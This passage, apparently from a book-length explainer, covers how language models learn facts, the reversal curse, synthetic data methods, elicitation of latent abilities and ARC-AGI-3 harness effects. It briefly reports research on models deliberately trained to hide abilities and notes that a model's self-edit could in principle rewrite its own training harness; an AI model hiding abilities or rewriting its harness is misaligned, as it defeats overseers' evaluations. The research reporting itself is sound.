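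Given a biography up to the point where a fact was due, the network predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Fine-tuning also taught it nearly all the answers about the first half of the people, but it averaged 9.7% on the other half. For that half, it got a third of the birth dates right, which come straight after the name, and did poorly on everything else. A network with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes. Fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction helped only slightly, so catastrophic forgetting was probably not the whole explanation.

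Allen-Zhu and Li then kept the facts and the network the same and changed only the biographies.

| What the network read about each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| One biography with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |

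To find out why variety mattered so much, they looked for the facts inside the network. They froze its parameters, fed it a biography, and trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the network's internal signals at several points in the text. When the network had been trained on only one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The network had learned that a certain birth date, city, university and major, in that order, are followed by Meta. A question about Anya Forger's employer gives only her name, so it lacks most of the details that would prompt the answer.

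In the reworded and shuffled biographies, the employer could come before or after any other fact, so the name was the only dependable cue. The classifier could then read all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy before the network had reached any of them in the text. When the network saw only a person's name, a classifier's accuracy at reading the facts closely matched the network's later accuracy at answering questions.

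The network trained on single biographies had therefore learned to recite a fact in its usual place, but not to retrieve it from a name, so there was little ability for fine-tuning to bring out. The questions required an immediate answer, so the experiment did not test whether such a network could first recite the whole biography and then find the fact in the text it had just produced.

Questions can replace rewording if the network sees them early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the network correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. The network initially learned facts about the first half from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers to pass the test.

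Training on varied text about other people also helped. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the network on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more natural version, with biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the celebrity biographies with a general collection of text did not have this effect. The network needed less text about each new person once it had trained on varied text of the same kind about others, and in this sense its sample efficiency came partly from its earlier experience.

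### The reversal curse

All of these questions go from a name to a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models can also go from the fact to the name. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in 30 of the facts and the description in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

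When the training text gave the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time and never supplied the name from the description. The 50.0% score was low partly because the test required an exact match.

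A score of zero could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities the models assigned to names. Given a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Changing the model size, using a second family of models and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help. Neither did adding other facts in both orders, which was meant to teach the models that statements can run either way. Rewording had helped with the invented biographies because it strengthened the link from name to fact, but the paraphrases here never trained the models in the opposite direction.

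The same models could reverse a statement when it was in their context. Given the statement and three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. They could therefore make the inference, but training on a statement did not teach them its reverse. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because each training step makes B more likely after A, without rewarding the model for making A more likely after B.

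"The Reversal Curse" also tested for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it correctly identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. This result fits the curse but is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had read and asked the reverse question only for pairs where it had already named the parent.

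Changing how a model trains can remove much of the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Meta's Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

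Reading in both directions does not ensure that a network can answer questions about what it has read. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It answered questions about majors and birth dates well but struggled with birth cities. They attribute this to the network learning to predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, so that training did little to connect the city to the person.

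*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome the reversal curse in ordinary next-word models, even a single-layer transformer, by changing only the training data. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage, seem to suffer less from it, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why. That paper also points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence is not always a fair test. For example, a model that learns that a poodle is a dog should not conclude that a dog is a poodle. *DiffER* (2026) still treats the curse as a problem for diffusion models, and warns that adding reversed examples fixes particular cases without reliably helping with new kinds of relation.

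Higher reversal scores may not mean that a model has learned a fact in a more general form. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two training methods based on hidden words on four reversal tests. The networks succeeded only when training had explicitly required them to predict the name or thing that answers the reversed question. The researchers also examined the trained networks, which seemed to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. If this holds for other remedies, they work by training the model in both directions, and the model still doesn't infer one direction from the other.

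### Turning a few documents into many

An organisation's internal documents may state each fact only once, in one order, so ordinary training on such a small collection would run into both of these problems. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing variety. They tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They then tested the model on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without the texts.

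Their method, EntiGraph, first has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document. The model then writes about how pairs and triples from that list are related, with the document in its context. For a linear algebra textbook, a passage might explain how vectors relate to linear spaces. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens of this material, about 350 times the length of the original text, and trained Llama on it for two passes.

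| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| No further training, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Retrieval here means searching the original documents for relevant passages and putting them in the model's context. It found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so it was a strong baseline. Training on the EntiGraph text improved results 80% as much as retrieval did, and combining the two worked slightly better than either alone.

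Training on the original documents alone left the model worse than before. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating a narrow set of texts so heavily damaged its general abilities, and that the texts expressed each fact in too few ways. Plain paraphrasing gave much slower gains, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens. They also considered whether Llama had picked up what GPT-4 already knew about these books. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts, lower than the trained Llama.

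To explain how text with no new facts could help, Yang and colleagues picture the facts as links between things. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model that only memorises will learn those two links and miss the one from A to C. An EntiGraph passage about A and C spells it out. In their mathematical model, accuracy after t new passages is approximately

accuracy(t) = p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

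Here p is the share of pairs that the original documents link directly, and C is the further share that they link through a chain. Some missing links are easier to find than others, so aₖ is the chance that one new passage makes a link of kind k explicit, and μₖ is the share of missing links that are of that kind. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't supply a link that doesn't follow from the originals. With suitable constants, this curve closely fits the measured scores up to 455 million tokens.

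The model does not account for false links, which a language model could generate. Yang and colleagues checked some of the generated text for a few of the books and found no errors, but they expect more errors with difficult material such as research papers.

### Models that write their own study material

EntiGraph used a much stronger model to write the training text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama write its own. They gave the model a document and asked it to propose ways of studying the material. For a historical period, it might suggest putting the events on a timeline. The model then applied each strategy to the document, and they trained it on the results.

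Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods and generated about 4 billion words of each kind of synthetic text. One test used obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about companies' financial filings.

| How the model learned the documents | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repetition of the originals | 15.9% | 10.5% |
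| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No further training, documents in the context | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did almost as well as giving the untrained model the right document. On the financial questions, many of which required reasoning about the figures, giving the model the document still worked far better than Active Reading. Telling the model in advance what kind of test to expect raised its Wikipedia score to 66.3% but slightly lowered its financial score.

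In a sample of 100 Wikipedia questions, the simpler method of generating questions and answers covered the tested facts at least as fully as Active Reading did. The Active Reading texts overlapped less with one another, and Lin and colleagues think this variety explains the method's better results, although they did not test its effect separately. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%) than after training on text it generated itself (66.3%).

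When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia documents to the collection, accuracy on the original questions fell sharply. They recovered the lost accuracy by making each training step much larger and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text, but they don't know why the ordinary text helped the model learn these facts. A weaker model's mistakes could be reasonable. When asked who won a particular engineering award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

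They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating 1 trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. They trained the model on four passes over this text, plus an equal amount of ordinary text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. That is more than half of what Meta originally used to train Llama 3 8B. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model's score rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than the 17.1% scored by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On two tests of more widely known facts, its scores rose by only two and four points.

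This was a large gain from data alone, but the model still missed most of the obscure questions. Some of these questions have no source in Wikipedia. Given Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of how much a model can store, limited capacity is unlikely to explain the other misses.

In these experiments, people designed the method of study, even when the model filled in the details. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) trains a model to make better choices about its own training. In its system, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and settings for a round of fine-tuning. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write self-edits like those that led to correct answers.

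One experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and puzzles from ARC, a benchmark by Chollet in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The researchers trained SEAL on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each test puzzle. After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it. The model solved none of the puzzles without changing its parameters.

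The experiment taught the model to find good training settings for itself, which is an improvement in U in the update rule. It did not extend what the model could learn under ideal conditions, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could learn to solve with the best possible settings. The method takes a lot of computation, because SEAL can test a self-edit only by training on it. With 15 self-edits for each of the 11 practice puzzles, one set of results required training 165 separate copies of the model.

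SEAL also limits how the model can change itself. The model chooses only training data and settings, while people supply the procedure that applies them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with an 8-billion-parameter model, has the same limit but points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the harness.

The amount of generated text can matter as much as the strategy for writing it. SEAL's researchers also used their method to teach a model facts from short passages, generating only five texts for each. *SPA* (2026) proposes a simple method of generating study texts, which its full title calls a "tough-to-beat" baseline, and compares it with others, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. The paper repeated SEAL's set-up with 200 passages. The model reached 58.2% accuracy with five texts per passage and did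 better with 27. An elaborate method should get credit for better learning only if it beats a simple one given the same amount of text.

### Which documents support recall and reasoning

A large commercial model is trained on too many documents for anyone to retrain it without each one. Researchers can estimate a document's effect with influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of that document. Berglund and colleagues report that Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that documents mentioning A before B had far more influence on whether a model produced B after A than documents with the opposite order. Documents with the English first also had much more influence on translation from English into Mandarin. This suggests that the reversal curse affects pretraining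 on real text as well as fine-tuning on text about invented celebrities.

A model may depend on different documents for recalling facts and for reasoning. To recall where someone was born, it needs to have read the birthplace or something that implies it. To solve a new equation, it needs procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something, which it could learn from documents about other equations. Ruis and colleagues state this view in the title of their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

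As with the celebrity biographies, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that earlier training changed how well a network learned from later text. The researchers trained models on abstract, structured data with no real-world content before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning in several subjects and at several model sizes, and it taught the models something that the ordinary data did not.

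Influence functions can be applied to realistic models, but they rely on a series of approximations. Training experiments can establish causes more directly because researchers control how the networks differ, but they usually have to use small networks and artificial facts. Allen-Zhu and Li later repeated their biography experiments with 20 million people and a network of 1 billion parameters and got similar results, and another group confirmed the results on a pretrained Llama with 7 billion parameters. Both networks are still small compared with current commercial models.

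Allen-Zhu and Li chose Anya Forger's birthplace and university at random, so one gives no clue to the other. Real facts about a person are often related, which could help a model learn them. Real text also describes many people in many ways, so ordinary pretraining is more like the celebrity experiment than the one with single biographies. A commercial model may therefore be able to answer questions about someone it has read about only once, and the 9.7% score cannot be used to estimate how often.

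## Experiments that draw out abilities a model already has

Someone testing a commercial model usually cannot control its training data, but they can ask their questions differently, look inside the network if its parameters are public, or train it a little further. If the score then rises, they may have taught the model something new, or they may have brought out an ability it already had, which researchers call *elicitation*.

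Researchers can't tell from a higher score alone whether a change added an ability or drew out one the model already had, so they look at how large the change was. If a very small change is enough, it can't have supplied much of the ability, so the model probably had most of it already.

### How small a change is enough

To compare a small change with a large one, researchers calculate the share of the gap that the small change recovers:

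share recovered = (elicited score − base score) / (fully trained score − base score)

Suppose a base model scores 20% on a test, and full fine-tuning, which can adjust every parameter, raises that to 80%. If a much smaller intervention gets the model to 50%, the intervention has recovered half the gap, because (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, measures how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when only a small number of parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with the rest left unchanged, recovered up to 50% of the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. This pattern held across different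 kinds of task, model sizes and model families, and when models had more computing power to use while answering.

If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is enough for about two sentences of English. The parameters were chosen at random, so the choice adds no information about the task. Training could therefore add at most 200 bytes of information from the examples to the model, however many examples the researchers used. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people took 47.6 bits to describe, so 200 bytes could specify the facts about at most 33 of them. At the 2 bits per parameter that their networks achieved, 100 parameters would hold the facts about four.

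Two hundred bytes can't hold a course in algebra, so the rest of the model must have supplied nearly everything behind the improvement. This doesn't show that the model already had the whole ability, because two hundred bytes can hold a short rule, and that might be all a model needs to combine two skills it has never used together. Whether this counts as drawing out an ability or teaching one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

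The 95% figure is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, about seven pages of text, which is enough to teach a good deal. The 50% figure is a best case, and the same number of parameters recovered less on other occasions. Even in the best case, the model may never have learned the missing half, or it may have learned it but the 100 random parameters were poorly suited to bringing it out. A researcher who searched for the most useful parameters might need fewer, which is why the paper describes its counts as upper bounds.

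Part of the recovered gap may also come from answer format. Suppose the base model in the example above can work out the answers to 60% of the questions, but the marking program accepts the format of only a third of those answers, so the model scores 20%. An update that taught it only the right format would raise its score to 60% and recover two-thirds of the gap. This would still be elicitation, but the model would be no better at solving problems. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) includes format control among the behaviours that a base model can often produce already and that further training mainly makes more consistent. The NeurIPS result held across several task formats, so one awkward format is less likely to explain all of it, but the result doesn't show how much of each gap came from format. *Excess Description Length of Learning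 Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

### Telling a hidden ability from a fast learner

Counting training examples gives weaker evidence of existing ability than counting parameters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports an experiment in which versions of Qwen2.5 were fine-tuned on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. This recovered substantial reasoning performance in the version with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse at solving problems, even though their validation loss improved, meaning they had become better at predicting text like the worked solutions.

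The largest model may have been the only one with a hidden ability to reason, which the 29 solutions brought out. Or it may have been a more sample-efficient learner, like the student in Sutskever's story who did well after only 100 hours of practice. Twenty-nine long solutions contain far more than 200 bytes. The researchers also got large improvements by training only 0.03% as many parameters, but for a model of this size that is still about 10 million, so the training could still have taught it a lot.

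Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that avoids counting either examples or parameters. They call it excess description length, or EDL, and it estimates how much useful information a model takes in during training:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before it trains on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A loss in bits is the amount of information the model would need to be given to get the answer right, so it is high when the model gave that answer a low probability. The formula adds up the losses during training and subtracts the amount that remains afterwards.

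Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's loss drops from 2 bits per answer to 0.5. The first model's loss drops after 10 examples, so its total loss is 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5 = 65 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits leaves an EDL of 15 bits. The second model's loss drops only after 60 examples, so its EDL is 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.5 − 50 = 90 bits. The second model had to take in six times as much information to reach the same loss.

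If the answers in the training data are random, the expected EDL is zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. But a single example can be very informative. The reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model that can already add can learn from one example which kind of reply the user wants.

If training only elicits an ability the model already has, Donoway and colleagues expect the model to take in steadily less from each example as the training set grows. If the model has to learn something with several parts, it may learn more from each new example than from the last until it has seen most of the parts. Learning the format can make these patterns harder to see, because it produces quick, easy progress at the start.

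The best way to check such a measure is to test it on an ability that researchers have taught the model themselves. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models a skill such as multiplication cut the information needed to learn a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Learning the related task then followed the pattern they expect from elicitation. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. These results support the argument from size, but they also suggest a continuous scale between elicitation and teaching.

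The size of the change also depends on how the model is trained. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added an adjustable component to a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters and trained that component with reinforcement learning. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. On harder competition problems, training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters gave 90% of the improvement. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

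An update a thousand times larger than 26 bytes is 26,000 bytes, so the same improvement could look like elicitation under one training method and teaching under the other. The difference may arise partly because a model imitating someone else's solution also has to learn its wording, whereas a model rewarded for correct answers can keep its own. Needing a large update under one method therefore doesn't show that the ability was missing. EDL doesn't resolve this, because it also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have so far worked it out only for training on example answers.

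### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Researchers can also look for hidden ability without training the model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares reading a model's probabilities with asking it a question, as Hu later did with Frank. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same results either way. Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and picking the more grammatical of two sentences. Reading the probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. The results of the two methods agreed less when the question was less like simple word prediction. Hu and Levy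 conclude that failing prompted questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Outsiders can't always make the direct measurement, though, and OpenAI has removed the option of reading arbitrary probabilities from one of its models.

The probabilities still come at the end of the network's computation, and some information may never reach them. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) looked at earlier stages. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version, pairs of sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". They recorded the network's internal signals at the end of each sentence and trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to tell good sentences from bad ones. For syntax, the probe scored 97%. When asked which sentence was better,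 the models scored 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A trained probe might have learned the task itself instead of reading off something the model knew. To check for this, He and colleagues replaced each sentence's internal signals with a fixed set of random numbers and trained the probe again. They then adjusted the original score:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + (0.5 − score on random numbers) / 0.5)

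A raw score of 97% is unchanged if the probe scores 50% on random numbers, but falls to about 78% if it scores 60%. This adjustment lowers the score of a probe that succeeds by recognising particular sentences. It doesn't rule out that the probe has learned to use information the model carries but never uses, so the 97% may overstate what the model could do with the right prompt.

The chat versions did much better than the base versions when asked about grammar, while the probe's scores hardly changed. The extra training therefore seems to have made it easier for the models to report what they already knew. It made much less difference to questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks.

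*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for facts. It compared what a model knows internally with what it expresses, using one definition of knowledge for both. For each question, it paired every correct answer collected with every incorrect one. Knowledge is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities, which gives its external knowledge, or from a probe on its internal signals, which gives its internal knowledge.

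One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Gekhman and colleagues accepted both Volvo answers as correct and compared each with four incorrect answers, making eight pairs. The correct answer had the higher output probability in three of the eight pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

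They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote books. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers from each model for every question. They also scored answers by asking the model whether each one was true, which was the best of the external methods. Internal knowledge was greater than external knowledge for every model and every kind of question. Internal scores were 40% higher on average, so an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the proportion of a language model's knowledge that is hidden varies between models.

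For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Any measure based on repeated attempts, including pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct), can therefore miss knowledge that the probe detects.

It also limits how much accuracy can improve by choosing better among the model's own answers. When the models chose the most probable token at each step, their average accuracy was 21.2%. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. The models couldn't reach that score unaided, because the researchers had to supply the missing answers.

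A reasonable objection is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A person who can't name the maker of a bus may still pick it out of a list, perhaps partly by ruling out the other options. If the model has produced only a few different wrong answers, a probe can also rank the right one first by luck. However, Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. The correct answers in that data were also ones the model had given as its first choice, which should have pushed the probe towards answers the model was likely to produce. The models therefore seem to have stored something about these facts. Whether that amounts to an ability depends on whether anyone can find a way for the model to use it.

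### Abilities that form before prompts reveal them

If a finished model can have hidden knowledge, a model in training may also gain knowledge some time before ordinary tests detect it. The small network that learned modular addition had a working method before its test results improved. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in models that generate images.

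Their pictures showed a single circle, which could be red or blue and large or small. They trained models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles from a description, with 2,048 images of each kind. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to be able to change colour and size independently.

Early in training, the models tended to get the more conspicuous property right and the other one wrong. If the difference in size was easier to see than the difference in colour, a description of a small blue circle might produce a small red one. Later, the drawings suddenly began to shift towards small blue circles. Park and colleagues also changed the network's internal signals directly, instead of relying on the description. From about the time of the shift, changing these signals could make the model draw small blue circles, well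 before the description alone could. They conclude that the model first learns to change colour and size separately, and only later learns to do so when asked.

Models learned colour faster when the red and blue in the training images contrasted more strongly, and learned size faster when the sizes differed more. A model could therefore fail a test partway through training because the data had made the ability slow to learn, or because the model had learned the ability but did not yet respond to the prompt.

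These were toy images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that large models behave similarly. Changing a model's internal signals is also more forceful than rewording a prompt, and someone who changed enough of them could dictate the picture. The result is convincing mainly because the training images included no small blue circles for the models to copy.

A language model can improve abruptly because it has learned something new, rather than because a hidden ability has surfaced. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines copies of Pythia models, a family of small open language models, saved at different points in training. Certain abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required. The timing varied between models that differed only in their random starting parameters.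 Other researchers had already found that models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their starting point, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what the same design and data could produce, even if the tester has elicited everything that model can do.

### The conditions of a test

For most users, elicitation has meant giving a model better instructions or a better set-up. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best-known early example. Park and colleagues recall that language models did poorly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, until researchers in follow-up work asked for intermediate steps and scores rose sharply. That prompt matters less now because developers train many models to reason before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for it. But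 the harness still determines how much of that reasoning stays available to the model later, which can have an even larger effect on a score.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the goal and how the objects behave, then plan a route to the goal. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. Scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so a model that wastes moves loses credit even if it finishes. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, as revised in April 2026, reports that the highest-scoring frontier model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

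In July, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text grew too long.

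OpenAI changed both by using its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised the record when space ran out (*compaction*). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer model.

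That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve its hidden reasoning between actions and compact long records. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

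| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games with the same parameters but different harnesses, so the difference is not a gain over time. The most widely spread comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which changes both the model and the harness. TNW corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that it had earlier printed the comparison without a warning. With both models on the Standard harness, the score still rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large difference that does reflect the change of model.

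The adapter meets the test for elicitation fairly well. It adds no information about the games beyond what Astra has already seen or worked out, so the extra 37 points reflect what the model can do when it keeps better track of its own experience. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. Those runs presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement may have come from a better record of the game.

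Each harness has a sensible use. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people would use the model. It also seems closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. That similarity counts in the adapter's favour by Firestone's standard of a species-fair comparison.

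However, giving a model more help doesn't always make a test fairer. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They are good evidence of what someone could achieve with Astra in practice, but not of what it could do under the players' conditions.

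### Lower bounds

A successful elicitation puts a lower bound on what a model can do. If Astra scores 99.9% with the adapter, it is capable of that score even if it does worse under other conditions. A failure shows only that the methods tried so far didn't work. On the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in July, no frontier model had got past the first level of one of the public games, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI changed the two settings. A tester who had seen only the leaderboard could easily have concluded that the model couldn't complete the game.

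Before accepting a low score, testers can try stronger ways of drawing out an ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several methods on models that researchers had trained to hide abilities, and found that light fine-tuning was generally the most effective. Methods that can change a model more are more likely to uncover a hidden ability, but also more likely to teach it instead. If a prompt of a few words succeeds, that is strong evidence that the model already had the ability, but failure shows very little. If full fine-tuning on thousands of examples succeeds, the training may have taught the ability, but failure is a fairly serious reason to doubt that the model had it.

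Repeated failures make a hidden ability less likely but can't rule it out, because the next prompt or harness might work. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, models failed in 1,000 attempts to produce some answers that a probe could identify immediately. To show that an ability is absent, researchers need other evidence, such as control over the model's training data. If they invent a person, choose her birth date at random and keep it out of that data, no elicitation method will recover the date except by luck. Allen-Zhu and Li used 67,200 possible dates, so a single guess would rarely be right.

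## Reinforcement learning experiments on whether practice adds ability

A model trained on articles or worked solutions learns by imitating other people's work. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and gets a score for each, so anything new it learns has to come from practice. The effect of practice is hard to study in language models because they have read so much before they start practising. It is easier to study in the board game Go, where DeepMind trained a program that started with only the rules.

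### Practice from a blank start

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at Go. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that learned without human games.

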